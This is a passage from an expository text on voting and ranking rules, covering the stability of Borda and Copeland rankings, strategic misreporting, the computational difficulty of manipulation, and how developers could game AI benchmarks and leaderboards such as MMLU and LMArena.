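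Gordienko and colleagues ran a bootstrap on the HELM results described earlier, in which models are ordered by pairwise majority across accuracy, answering time and length of output. They had 4,731 combinations of a model set and an exam subject, and kept the 3,825 in which the majorities formed a ranking. For each subject they drew 10,000 resamples of the exam items, using the same items for every model, and recalculated all three measures.

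| Measures recalculated | Original winner still beats every other model | Whole order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Answering time only | 98.2% | 95.9% |
| All three | 87.1% | 75.6% |

With no cycle and no drawn pairs, the majority order is also the Copeland order, so these figures show how steady a Copeland ranking can be. They probably overstate how steady a large leaderboard would be. None of the sets had more than nine models and many had only three, and a short list has fewer close pairs that could flip. The study also left out every case that already had a cycle. It resampled the exam items behind each measure but kept the same three measures, so the figures don't show what would happen with other measures.

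The same study tested how small errors in the answering times affect the ranking. When each model's time could vary by up to 10% in either direction, the winner stayed the same under every possible combination of errors in 85.5% of cases, and the whole order did in 67.3%. Some of the instability in a ranking by majorities therefore comes from measurement error, which adding exam items would not remove.

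### Choosing the rule that agrees with itself

Resampling can also help to choose between rules. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose a method called Aggregation by Consistency. It randomly assigns each voter to one of two groups, applies every candidate rule to each group, and measures how far each rule's two rankings disagree. It repeats this over many random splits and picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

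The measure of disagreement counts the pairs of competitors that the two rankings put in opposite orders, plus half a point for each pair that is tied in either ranking. Without the half point, a rule that always declared everyone equal would have zero disagreement. Berker and colleagues also consider only rules that treat all competitors alike, because a rule that listed them alphabetically would always produce the same ranking and so would also have zero disagreement.

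The five-question example can be split into two groups in 32 equally likely ways. On average, the two Borda rankings disagree on 1.13 of the three pairs of competitors and the two Copeland rankings on 1.41, so the method selects Borda. Part of the gap comes from splits where Borda ties two competitors, which counts as half a disagreement, while Copeland reverses them, which counts as a full one.

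Agreement between halves is a sensible guide if more consistent rules also tend to be more accurate. Berker and colleagues tested this on rankings simulated from two standard statistical models, where the true order was known. For each model, the most consistent rule also came closest to the true order, and it was the rule that statistical theory recommends for that model.

Their results on real data vary with the setting:

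- **Telescope proposals.** Reviewers each ranked ten of more than 1,600 proposals for time on a radio telescope in Chile. Borda did about as well as the best scale of points that a computer search could find. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before counting, a change that had been under consideration, made the halves disagree more.
- **Formula One.** Over the seasons from 1991 to 2018, with races as voters, the sport's recent points scales were clearly more consistent than Borda. These scales give nothing for the lower places, which may depend more on luck.
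- **City elections.** In 21 of 25 American elections, some rule gave identical rankings on both halves, but it was not the same rule each time.

A high consistency score is only evidence that another sample of the same kind would give a similar ranking. If a test has too much algebra, both halves will too, so the imbalance won't lower the score. Each half also has only half the questions, which may favour rules that do well on small samples over rules that would do better on the full set.

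Choosing the rule from the data also brings back the pooling problem. The method can pick the same rule for two sets of voters and a different one when they are pooled. Although every rule on the list is monotonic, a competitor can also fall after moving up on some ballots, because the new ballots can change which rule the method picks. Berker and colleagues found that such failures are rare and proved that avoiding either kind would mean giving up other reasonable properties of the method. An organiser can avoid both by running the comparison on last year's results and fixing the rule before this year's questions go out.

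## When those who supply the rankings misreport them

Fixing the rule in advance stops an organiser from choosing it to suit the results, but it doesn't stop people from misreporting their rankings. A table of race times or marked answers can contain mistakes but not lies. In other cases, each question is a person who supplies a ranking, such as a voter, a member of a prize jury, a skating judge, or a rater who compares the answers of AI models. Someone who cares about the result may get an outcome they prefer by submitting a ranking they don't believe, which is called *strategic ranking*.

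Misreporting matters more when the people ranking have a stake in the result. A rater who compares two unlabelled answers for an hourly wage gains nothing by lying. A scientist who ranks grant proposals that compete with her own can gain by ranking the best of them low. Llull's electors, who were also the candidates, faced the same temptation, because each still voted on the 105 pairs that didn't include him, and 14 of those set his strongest rival against somebody else. Outsiders can also bribe judges or flood a public leaderboard with false votes, and the next section covers these cases.

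### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the rule can't entirely remove the temptation to misreport. The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, covers every rule that always picks exactly one winner, uses no randomness and allows any of at least three competitors to win. Under such a rule, some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, unless one voter is a dictator, meaning that the winner is always that voter's favourite among the competitors that can win.

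When these conditions don't all hold, some voting rules never reward misreporting. One is majority voting between two competitors. Another is to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, but then a competitor ranked first by 1% of voters has a 1% chance of winning.

The proof uses Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule never rewards a strategic ranking, and A wins. If one voter changes their ballot without moving anyone from below A to above A, then A must still win. Suppose some X won instead. If the old ballot has X above A, a voter whose true ranking is the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot has A above X, so does the new one, and a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one.

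The next step turns this rule, which names only a winner, into one that produces a full ranking. To compare A with B, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and rank the winner higher. A third competitor, Z, can't win, because it would then still win after we moved A above B on every ballot, and A must win when every ballot puts it first. Changes lower down the ballots don't affect whether A or B wins, so the ranking of A against B depends only on how each voter orders those two, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

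The comparisons also can't form a cycle. If A wins when every voter ranks A, B and C above the rest, it still wins after B or C moves down, so it beats both. Arrow's theorem then implies that a single voter decides every comparison and therefore the winner.

The theorem guarantees only that a voter can gain by misreporting in at least one case. It doesn't establish how often such cases arise, how much a voter must know to notice one, or how hard it is to work out the right ballot.

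### Burying a rival under Borda

If the five questions of the running example are five voters, three sincerely rank the competitors A, B, C and the other two B, C, A, so B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6. The three who prefer A can make A win by moving B to last place.

| A-supporters who submit A, C, B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 5 | 4 |
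| Three | 6 | 4 | 5 |

*Burying* means ranking a strong rival lower than one believes it deserves. *Compromising* means ranking an acceptable competitor above one's favourite to keep out a worse one. Fox and Bruyns looked for compromising in American ballots.

One could defend this burying, since three of the five voters really do put A first. But if all three A-supporters bury B, the two B-supporters can respond by submitting C, B, A, which gives C 7 points, A 6 and B 2. They prefer C to A, so this result is better for them than A winning. C now wins, although all five voters sincerely rank it below B.

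An outsider can also win when no voter compromises. Suppose five voters rank A, B, C, five rank B, A, C, and one ranks C, A, B.

| Who buries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| The five B-supporters | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Both groups of five | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Each group buries its rival under the competitor that seems harmless, and that competitor wins with ten of the eleven voters ranking it last.

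Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson show in *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules* that misreporting can backfire even with two voters. If one ranks A, B, C and the other B, A, C, then A and B tie on 3 Borda points. Either voter can make their favourite win outright by ranking the other's favourite last. If both do this, all three competitors tie on 2 points, and a random draw may elect C, which both voters like least.

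Burying becomes more powerful as the number of competitors grows. A judge who sincerely ranks X just above W gives X a one-point lead over W. If the judge instead puts X first and W last among 20 competitors, the lead is 19 points, enough to cancel 19 honest judges who each rank W just above X.

Borda knew the objection that voters could misreport their rankings, and reportedly answered that his scheme was meant only for honest men. Some historians think the Academy of Sciences dropped it partly because members had learned how to manipulate it. Kiribati's parliament used a version of the Borda count to nominate presidential candidates from 1979 until 2002, and tactical voting was important in the process from at least 1991.

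### Copeland and the tie-break

Copeland gives voters fewer ways to gain by misreporting. In the five-voter example, A wins under Copeland, and the two voters who prefer B or C already rank A last, so misreporting cannot help them.

A case where a voter can do something needs only three ballots: B, A, C; A, B, C; and C, A, B. A beats both of the others 2–1 and wins. The first voter prefers B, and submits B, C, A instead. C now beats A 2–1, while A still beats B and B still beats C. That is a majority cycle, and all three have a Copeland score of 0. What the voter gains depends on how the organiser breaks the tie:

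| Tie-break | Winner | For the first voter |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | A | no change |
| Reverse alphabetical order | C | worse |
| The first voter chairs the panel and decides | B | better |
| A fair draw | each with a chance of 1/3 | depends |

Borda scores can't break the tie, because all three competitors have 3 points. If a fair draw decides the winner, lying gives the voter a better result on average when they value A below the midpoint of their values for B and C.

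Because the draw can go either way, researchers disagree about whether to count such cases as manipulation. Reyhani and colleagues count a change only if it does not lower the chance of electing the voter's favourite, one of the voter's top two, and so on down the ballot. Here the chance of electing B rises from 0 to 1/3, but the chance of electing either B or A falls from 1 to 2/3, so they wouldn't count it. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025) explains more generally that whether a rule that can return ties is manipulable depends on how voters compare sets of winners and on what they know. Its detailed analysis, which includes Borda, uses the Kelly extension, a strict standard under which a voter prefers one set to another only if nothing in the first is worse than anything in the second.

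The earlier argument about one voter and three candidates also applies to groups of voters and to more candidates. Voters who prefer X to the Condorcet winner W have already ranked X above W, so they can't make X beat W, however many of them change their ballots. They can only make W lose to another candidate. With five or more candidates, X can sometimes win the resulting cycle outright instead of relying on a tie-break.

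Under Copeland, voters cannot gain by misreporting if the ballots, false ones included, always produce a Condorcet winner. Single-peaked ballots from an odd number of voters always do. In the running example, with the competitors on a line in the order A, B, C, the burying ballot A, C, B is not single-peaked because it puts the middle competitor last, so an organiser who knew the line could reject it. Under Borda, voters could still gain by misreporting with single-peaked ballots. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, so that A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two both submit B, C, A, which is also single-peaked, B wins by 7 to 6.

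Borda needs a much odder restriction to be safe from lies, and real judges' opinions don't fit it. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* proves that, among sets of permitted rankings that are varied enough in a technical sense, Borda never rewards a lie, however ties are broken, only if the set consists of one fixed order and its cyclic shifts. With three competitors, those could be A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A voter who holds the first of these gives A one point more than B. Submitting B, C, A instead would give A two points fewer than B, and submitting C, A, B would still give A one point more, so neither lie widens A's lead over B.

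### How often a lie would pay

With three voters and three competitors there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible sets of ballots, few enough to check one by one. If the organiser breaks ties alphabetically, a single voter could gain by lying in 51 of these sets (24%) under Borda and in 24 (11%) under Copeland. All 24 are also among Borda's 51, and in half of the 24 the sincere ballots form a cycle.

*Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation* (Favardin, Lepelley and Serais, 2002) gives the most direct comparison for larger electorates. They worked out exactly when a single voter or a coalition can manipulate each rule with three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking. For a single voter, both rules become less vulnerable as the electorate grows, and Borda is always substantially more vulnerable than Copeland. For coalitions, they found that Borda was also more vulnerable in small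 electorates, but they could not derive a general formula for it.

Copeland isn't safer on every set of ballots, as *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation* also points out. Here is a case with five voters that a reader can check:

| Voters | Sincere ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B beats A 4–1 and C 3–2, so it wins under Copeland. If the first voter submits A, C, B instead of A, B, C, then C beats B 3–2. A still beats C 3–2, so the three form a cycle and tie. The alphabetical tie-break then elects A, although four of the five voters rank A below B. Under Borda, B leads with 7 points to 4 each for A and C. The same lie changes the scores to 6 for B, 5 for C and 4 for A, so B still wins, and no other voter or group can gain by lying either. The lie works under Copeland because it reverses the narrow 3–2 result between B and C, but under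 Borda B's large lead over A also counts and keeps B ahead.

Borda does better when compared with other ways of giving points. Donald Saari argued in 1990 that with three candidates its scale is the least open to manipulation by small groups. His claim covers only scales of points, so it doesn't conflict with Copeland's advantage. It may not hold for more candidates, since later work found that scales of points compare quite differently once there are five or six. Pritchard and Slinko note that exact figures exist mainly for three candidates, and that researchers have otherwise relied on simulation.

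Under impartial culture, where ballots are random, some coalition can manipulate almost every large election under many rules, so this model doesn't help compare those rules. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) therefore uses a model in which a share *s* of the voters hold the same ranking and the rest choose at random. Each rule has a threshold value of *s*. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always manipulate the result when *s* is below the threshold and almost never when *s* is above it.

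For Borda the threshold follows from a short calculation. Let the shared ranking begin A, B. The random ballots balance out, so A leads B by *s* points per voter. The voters who prefer B to A make up (1 − *s*)/2 of the electorate, and with L competitors they rank B above A by (L + 1)/3 places on average. If they all put B first and A last, the gap becomes L − 1 places, an increase of 2(L − 2)/3. They can spread the middle places so that nobody else overtakes B. B therefore wins if (1 − *s*)(L − 2)/3 is greater than *s*, which means that

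*s* < (L − 2)/(L + 1)

Copeland has a different safeguard, which applies when, for any two rivals D and E, more than half of the voters prefer A to both. Durand calls such an A a *resistant Condorcet winner*. To elect D, a coalition would have to make A lose to someone, say E. But the voters who prefer A to both D and E have no reason to join, and because they are a majority, A still beats E. In the model, the share of voters who prefer A to both is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3, which is more than half whenever *s* is above one quarter, however many competitors there are.

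| Competitors | Borda: a coalition can succeed if *s* is below | Copeland: no coalition can succeed if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 73% | 25% |
| 20 | 86% | 25% |

With three competitors, Borda and Copeland are equally vulnerable to misreporting, but each added competitor makes Borda more vulnerable relative to Copeland. Some other Condorcet rules resist misreporting better than Copeland does. Durand groups Copeland with Black's rule, since the behaviour of both depends on this demanding condition, while minimax and Nanson's method are safe under weaker ones.

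Simulations published in 2023 used ballots from 162 American elections with 3 to 11 candidates, and from 2,243 mock elections between films, based on Netflix users' ratings. A resistant Condorcet winner existed in 41% of the American elections and 7% of the film ones, so Copeland was guaranteed to be safe from coalitions only in those elections. Coalitions could manipulate Borda more often than a count of first places. With eleven films, they could elect on average about eight of the ten losers under Borda.

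Copeland also looked better than minimax in those simulations, but the software couldn't search every possible strategy for Copeland, so its figure was only a lower bound. Durand improved the search and tested the model on the same two collections. The model ranked most rules correctly by how often a coalition could succeed, without any adjustment to the data.

All these coalition figures are upper limits on what would happen in practice. They assume that everyone who would gain joins in and follows instructions, and that nobody on the other side responds. Reyhani and colleagues suggest measuring the difficulty of recruitment by how many voters an organiser would have to interview at random to find enough who are willing to lie. A small group can rarely change the result in a large electorate. According to a result by Xia that Durand cites, the chance that a group of B voters can change an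 impartial-culture election of n voters is proportional to B/√n for many standard rules, until it nears 1. Going from 100 voters to 10,000 therefore makes the chance about ten times smaller for a group of the same size.

### What a voter has to know

Suppose 51 of 100 voters put A first. A wins under Copeland even if those 51 don't know how the others will vote and don't coordinate. Under Borda, they may need both that knowledge and coordination for A to win. If they sincerely rank A, B, C and the other 49 rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 149 points to 102. If all 51 instead bury B by ranking A, C, B, then A wins with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98.

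But they have to bury the right rival. If the 49 actually rank C, B, A, then burying B gives C 149 points. Splitting their second places evenly between B and C wouldn't save the 51 either, because the rival the others back would still get at least 123 points to A's 102. With an even split and no knowledge of the other ballots, A's supporters need 58 of the 100 votes to be sure of winning.

A voter in a small committee can more easily tell how the others will vote, and each vote has more influence. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well a single voter can manipulate an election with partial information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, where everyone else voted sincerely. Each network received one voter's own valuation of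 the candidates and one kind of poll, such as each candidate's number of first places, the margins between every pair of candidates, or only the expected winner. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers used networks of 26 sizes, so that the size needed to learn a strategy that benefited the voter would indicate how difficult the strategy was.

Networks learned to manipulate Borda profitably from limited information. Instant-runoff voting mostly resisted them, even though a voter who knew every ballot could exploit it quite profitably. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect Condorcet winners, were the most resistant of the eight rules, ahead of Black's rule and Nanson's method. Holliday and colleagues didn't test Copeland, so their results support the idea that Condorcet rules can resist a partly informed voter but don't show how well Copeland does.

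With only three candidates, a lone voter gains little from knowing the others' ballots. Under Borda, if the voter prefers X to a rival W, changing their ballot can improve X's score relative to W's by at most one point. This can turn a one-point defeat into a tie, as the table of burying ballots shows, but it can't turn a defeat into an outright win.

With four candidates, a voter can compromise and bury on the same ballot. Suppose two voters rank C, B, D, A and a third ranks A, B, C, D. C leads B by 7 Borda points to 6. The third voter can't elect A but prefers B to C, and so submits B, A, D, C, compromising by moving B up to first and burying C by moving it down to last. B then leads C by 7 to 6.

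### How hard the right ballot is to find

In 1989 three operations researchers proposed a different kind of protection. A rule might be manipulable in principle but so complicated that nobody could work out how. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, first showed that neither Borda nor Copeland has this protection against a single voter who knows the other ballots. A simple method finds the right ballot if there is one:

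1. Put the favourite first.
2. In the next place, put any remaining competitor that can go there without overtaking the favourite.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point nobody fits, no ballot can elect the favourite.

In the running example, the four ballots other than one A-supporter's give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. If the supporter puts A first, A reaches 6. Putting B second would give B 7, so the supporter puts C second, which gives C 3, and B last, which leaves B on 6. The ballot A, C, B therefore ties A with B, which counts as success here.

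Giving up when nobody fits is correct because no other ballot would elect the favourite either. Suppose one did. The unplaced competitor ranked highest on that ballot is above all the other unplaced ones, so its score is at least as high as it would have been in the place where it didn't fit, and it would still overtake the favourite. The argument requires only that a competitor's score depends on whom the ballot ranks below it and never falls when that set grows, which is true of both Borda and Copeland.

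Second-order Copeland breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each competitor beat, so placing one competitor higher can raise the score of another that has beaten it. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that under this rule it is NP-complete to find a ballot that makes a chosen competitor win. This means that no known method finds one quickly in every case, although computing the winner is easy. The proof also covers the last round of a tournament, where a team might want to know which results would make its player the winner.

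Two voters who work together face a harder problem under Borda. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (2014) that it is NP-hard. Betzler and colleagues independently proved the same result, and both proofs first appeared in 2011. The hard part is sharing out the lower places. Both voters put their favourite first, which fixes its total and limits how many points they can give each rival without letting it overtake. Each ballot must use every lower score once, so the voters must find two orderings of the rivals whose combined scores keep every rival within its limit.

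When there is no slack, this becomes the known puzzle of finding two orderings of the numbers 1 to q that add up, position by position, to given targets. For the targets 3, 4, 6 and 7, the orderings 1, 3, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 work. The targets 2, 2, 8 and 8 have the same total but are impossible, because each 2 must be 1 + 1 and each ordering contains only one 1. No known fast method settles every such puzzle.

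Manipulating a Borda election can be computationally hard even when there are few other voters. Betzler and colleagues needed only three sincere ballots for their hardness proof. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) studies two manipulators against two other voters, one of whom has a ballot of weight w. The problem is easy if w is at most 1 and NP-complete if w is greater than 1.

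Copeland is known to be hard for two manipulators to manipulate when a drawn pair is worth any value from 0 to 1 except one half. For one half, the usual value, *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) listed the question as unanswered, and *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) did not include it among the hard cases. That case still appears to be open.

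The 2016 paper does settle a related question for every value of a draw, including one half. Suppose one manipulator knows the other ballots except for the order of up to ten pairs of competitors on each, and wants a ballot that succeeds however those pairs are ordered. Under Copeland, it is computationally hard to decide whether such a ballot exists. Under most other common rules, the same problem is easy for one manipulator.

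None of this gives an organiser much security. NP-hardness means that every known fast method fails on some cases, but those cases may be rare. Simple shortcuts for Borda tested by Davies and colleagues found the smallest possible group of manipulators in 99% of their test cases. The proofs also assume that the number of competitors can grow without limit. With five competitors there are only 120 possible ballots, so two manipulators have 7,260 combinations to choose from, which a laptop can check almost instantly.

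On the real ballots from American elections and Netflix ratings, whenever a coalition could manipulate a Borda count, it could do so with a simple strategy. Every member put the chosen competitor first and the sincere winner last, and left the rest in their true order. A coalition can agree on this by word of mouth, without solving the puzzle with the two lists.

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods offer somewhat more protection, because a false ballot that helps in one round of elimination can backfire in the next. Davies and colleagues proved that finding a successful manipulation of either method is NP-hard even for a lone voter, and their shortcuts for finding one worked much less well against these two methods than against Borda.

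## When competitors or organisers game the ranking

A ranking can be unfair even when the judges are honest and the marks are accurate. A competitor may have practised on the questions it faces, its owner may have entered several versions of it, or whoever chose the questions may have favoured its best subjects. Every per-question ranking is then correct, but the final ranking misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of general ability.

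### Preparing for particular questions

Many AI benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model on the questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues asked how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train a chosen model on to put it first. They assume that training on a dataset moves the chosen model to the top of that dataset's ranking, while the other models keep their order and the chosen model does as well as before on the other datasets.

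Voting theorists call this problem *shift bribery*, which Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko introduced in *Swap Bribery* (2009). A briber pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots without reordering the others. On a benchmark, each dataset is a voter, and training on it is the bribe. The price is *all-or-nothing*, because training on a dataset costs the same however far the model rises. Rising never hurts a competitor under Borda or Copeland, so the developer may as well take the model to the top of that dataset's ranking.

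Suppose that in the five-question example the developer of C, which is last under both rules, can train on some of the questions. C has 2 Borda points, 4 behind A and 5 behind B. Training on question 1 changes its order from A, B, C to C, A, B. C gains two points while A and B lose one each, so both gaps close by 3. To win by pairwise majorities, C must overtake A on one of the three questions where A is ahead of it, and B on three of the five where B is ahead.

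| What C has to make up | Gain from each of Q1–Q3 | Gain from each of Q4 and Q5 | C needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points against A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Borda points against B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Questions against A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Questions against B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the first three questions are enough under Borda, and any three questions are enough for the majorities.

Each rival adds a row to this table, and the developer wants the fewest questions that satisfy every row. This is hard in general because a question that helps against one rival may not help against another. Gordienko and colleagues prove that choosing the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under Borda, and therefore under mean win rate when no question has ties. Finding the smallest set for pairwise majority is also NP-hard.

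Neither result protects a benchmark of ordinary size. Standard optimisation software found the exact minimum number of datasets for every model on two real benchmarks, and the whole study took at most about two hours on a laptop. Under Borda, a fast method also exists that uses at most one and a half times the minimum, plus one.

In theory, a cheap bribe is harder to find under Copeland than under Borda. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) gives a fast method that comes as close as one likes to the cheapest bribe under Borda, and strong evidence that no fast method comes even roughly close under Copeland. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (2015), where having only a few voters makes the problem manageable under Borda but not under Copeland.

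With all-or-nothing prices, a small number of voters leaves few combinations to search. A developer with 24 datasets has about 17 million sets to choose from, and a computer can check them one by one. A developer willing to overpay can skip the search, since training on any majority of the datasets makes the model the Condorcet winner.

Shift bribery can also measure how close a competitor came to winning. Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat suggest applying it to Formula One, treating races as voters and counting the seconds a driver would have needed to gain places. The result is the smallest speed-up that would have made that driver champion. Under Borda, moving up one place gains a point and takes one from the competitor passed, so closing a gap of 5 points takes between three and five moves. In the example, C can tie for first with three moves, by passing both rivals on question 1 and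 B on question 2.

### Why mean win rate held up better

Gordienko and colleagues used results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam and for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. For each model, they assumed a perfect score on any dataset it trained on and found the fewest datasets it would have to train on to rank first. The table shows the median of this number across the models.

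| Benchmark and models | Average score | Median score | Mean win rate | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all 22 | 16 | 23 | 44.5 | 29 |
| MMLU, best 6 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 21 | 18 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, all 4,507 | 13 | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best 1,127 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 12 |

A typical model has to train on 78% of MMLU or 92% of BIG-Bench Hard to come first by mean win rate. When models are ranked by average score, the usual method, 28% of MMLU or 54% of BIG-Bench Hard is enough.

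The reason is that a model gains very little by coming first on a dataset where the leader is already near the top. Suppose the leader beats 95% of a large field on the average dataset and the chosen model beats 50%. The chosen model beats everyone on a dataset it trains on, which gains it 5 points on the leader, but it loses 45 points on every other dataset. To catch up, it therefore needs to train on nine datasets for each one it doesn't train on, or 90% of the benchmark. The specialist in the section on Borda points, which came first or last on every question, needed 19 first places out of 20 for the same reason.

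A perfect mark can gain a model much more under the average score. If the leader averages 80% and the chosen model 60%, the model will lead by an average of 20 points on the datasets it is trained on and trail by an average of 20 on the rest, so training on half the datasets is enough to draw level. The developer can train on fewer by picking those where the model has the most room for improvement.

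Under pairwise majority, a dataset that a model has trained on counts as a full win against every rival, so training on half of the datasets, rounded up, is always enough. That is 29 of 57 datasets or 12 of 24, exactly what the typical model needed. The study counted a 12–12 draw as enough, but a model would need 13 to be sure of first place under Copeland.

Borda's advantage depends on a large field with a dominant leader. In the five-question example, where the leader B beats only 70% of the field, C needs to game two questions to reach the top under Borda and three under pairwise majority. The advantage also shrinks among the models with the most reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, the number of models that could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer was 44 under the average score, 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. The difference between 22 and 15 is too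 small to say with confidence which of those two rules is harder to game.

The study's assumptions mostly make cheating look easier than it is. Leaked questions may raise a score only partway, and training on them can make a model worse at other things. Either effect would increase the number of datasets that a real developer needs. But the study also assumes that the developer has to obtain each dataset separately. If all 57 subjects leak in one file, a rule that requires good results across many subjects offers no protection, because the developer can train on all of them.

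The order of the rules on MMLU stays the same when training on a dataset with more questions counts as more effort. The typical model then has to train on 60% of the exam's 14,042 questions under mean win rate, 26% under pairwise majority and 16% under the average score.

Resistance to this kind of cheating is only one consideration. The Stanford team behind HELM started with mean win rate and switched to average scores for a new version in 2025. The team's reasons were that win rates depend on which models are compared and that small differences in score can change them a lot.

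### Entering extra competitors

That dependence on the field gives owners another way to help a competitor. Under Borda, a newcomer C adds to A's lead over B whenever A does better against C than B does. The clearest case is a C that usually loses to A and beats B. Suppose people vote on pairs, B wins 55% of its votes against A, and a fourth competitor, D, loses more often to B than to A:

| Share of votes won | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Total |
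|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60% | 50% | 155 |
| B | 55% | 40% | 80% | 175 |

B leads A by 20 points under the Borda count. Each extra copy of C adds 60 points to A's total and 40 to B's, so one copy ties them and a second puts A ahead, even though A's results haven't changed. C gains nothing from being entered three times.

This trick would not work if every competitor had a single strength, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The stronger of A and B would then also do better against C, so with enough votes, adding copies of C could only widen its lead. The trick works only with a competitor like A, which does better against one opponent than its overall level would suggest.

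This happens with real AI models often enough to matter. Fleisig and colleagues tested the effect, which they call *strategic nomination*, on about 100,000 public LMArena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, then added as many as ten copies of it. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most gains were between one and seven places. Models just below a tight cluster rose most easily because a small change in score moved them past several rivals.

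These figures may overstate what a real attempt would achieve. The copies reused the original's votes, including any lucky ones, and the search picked whichever model those votes favoured most. A real copy would collect new votes, so some of the luck would disappear.

Ordinary entries have the same effect without anyone planning it. Fleisig and colleagues removed each family of related models and compared the order of the remaining models with and without it. Including a family moved some models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained only part of this.

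One defence is to give less weight to results near the bottom. Nauru elects its parliament with a *harmonic* version of Borda, which gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Moving from second to first is worth six times as much as moving from fourth to third, so weak extra candidates matter less. Studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite found that tactics which worked in Kiribati under ordinary Borda seemed far less effective in Nauru.

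Fleisig and colleagues adapted this to votes on pairs. They first order the models by how many others each one beats, then count a win by the model in place r as 1/r of a vote. A setting between 0 and 1 mixes this weighting with ordinary counting. The third column shows roughly how many of the 1,485 model pairs change order from the ordinary ranking before anyone adds copies.

| Harmonic share | Largest gain from copies, in places | Pairs of models reordered | Average best gain, in places |
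|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 2.74 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 5 | 2.74 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 19 | 2.63 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 40 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 12 | 110 | 4.39 |

They prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain does not fall, however, so small manipulations remain as easy as before. This setting also changes the order of about 40 pairs of models even if nobody cheats. Full harmonic weighting reorders more pairs and makes the average gain larger than under ordinary counting.

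### Copies of one's own model

A company can also gain by entering copies of its own model, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each copy collects its own votes, so the copies' scores differ by chance, and the company advertises the highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the *lottery ticket* effect in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. If the chance error in each score is independent and has a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two copies averages about 6 points above the model's true level, and the best of five about 12.

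The copies also change the competition for everyone else, which can help or hurt the company. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small, changing any model's chance of winning by at most a constant times 1/√s, where s is the number of votes on each pair. The extra chance at first place that a copy provides outweighs this effect when the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. That is common on LMArena, where the top model won only 58% of its votes against the 20th at the time of the study. In an earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues, two identical copies of one model finished several places apart.

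Collecting more votes per pair would reduce the effect of luck, but it takes money and time. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each company also ranks its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores.

Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and lists copy 1 above copy 2. If they earn 1310 and 1290 from the votes, both keep their scores. If copy 1 earns 1290 and copy 2 earns 1310, the rule lowers copy 2 to 1290. Either way, the company's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so it gains nothing by entering the second copy. The rule also makes the ranking more accurate if companies know which of their models are better and report it truthfully. It does not prevent strategic nomination by someone who enters near-copies of a rival's model under another name.

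### Steering the questions

On an open leaderboard the users write the questions, so someone who wants a model to rise can keep asking about whatever it does best and vote honestly on the answers. Fleisig and colleagues call this *strategic prompting*. They tested it by finding the language in which each model ranked highest, then adding up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, about a tenth of the data.

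| Model | Language | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38 | 23 |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46 | 32 |

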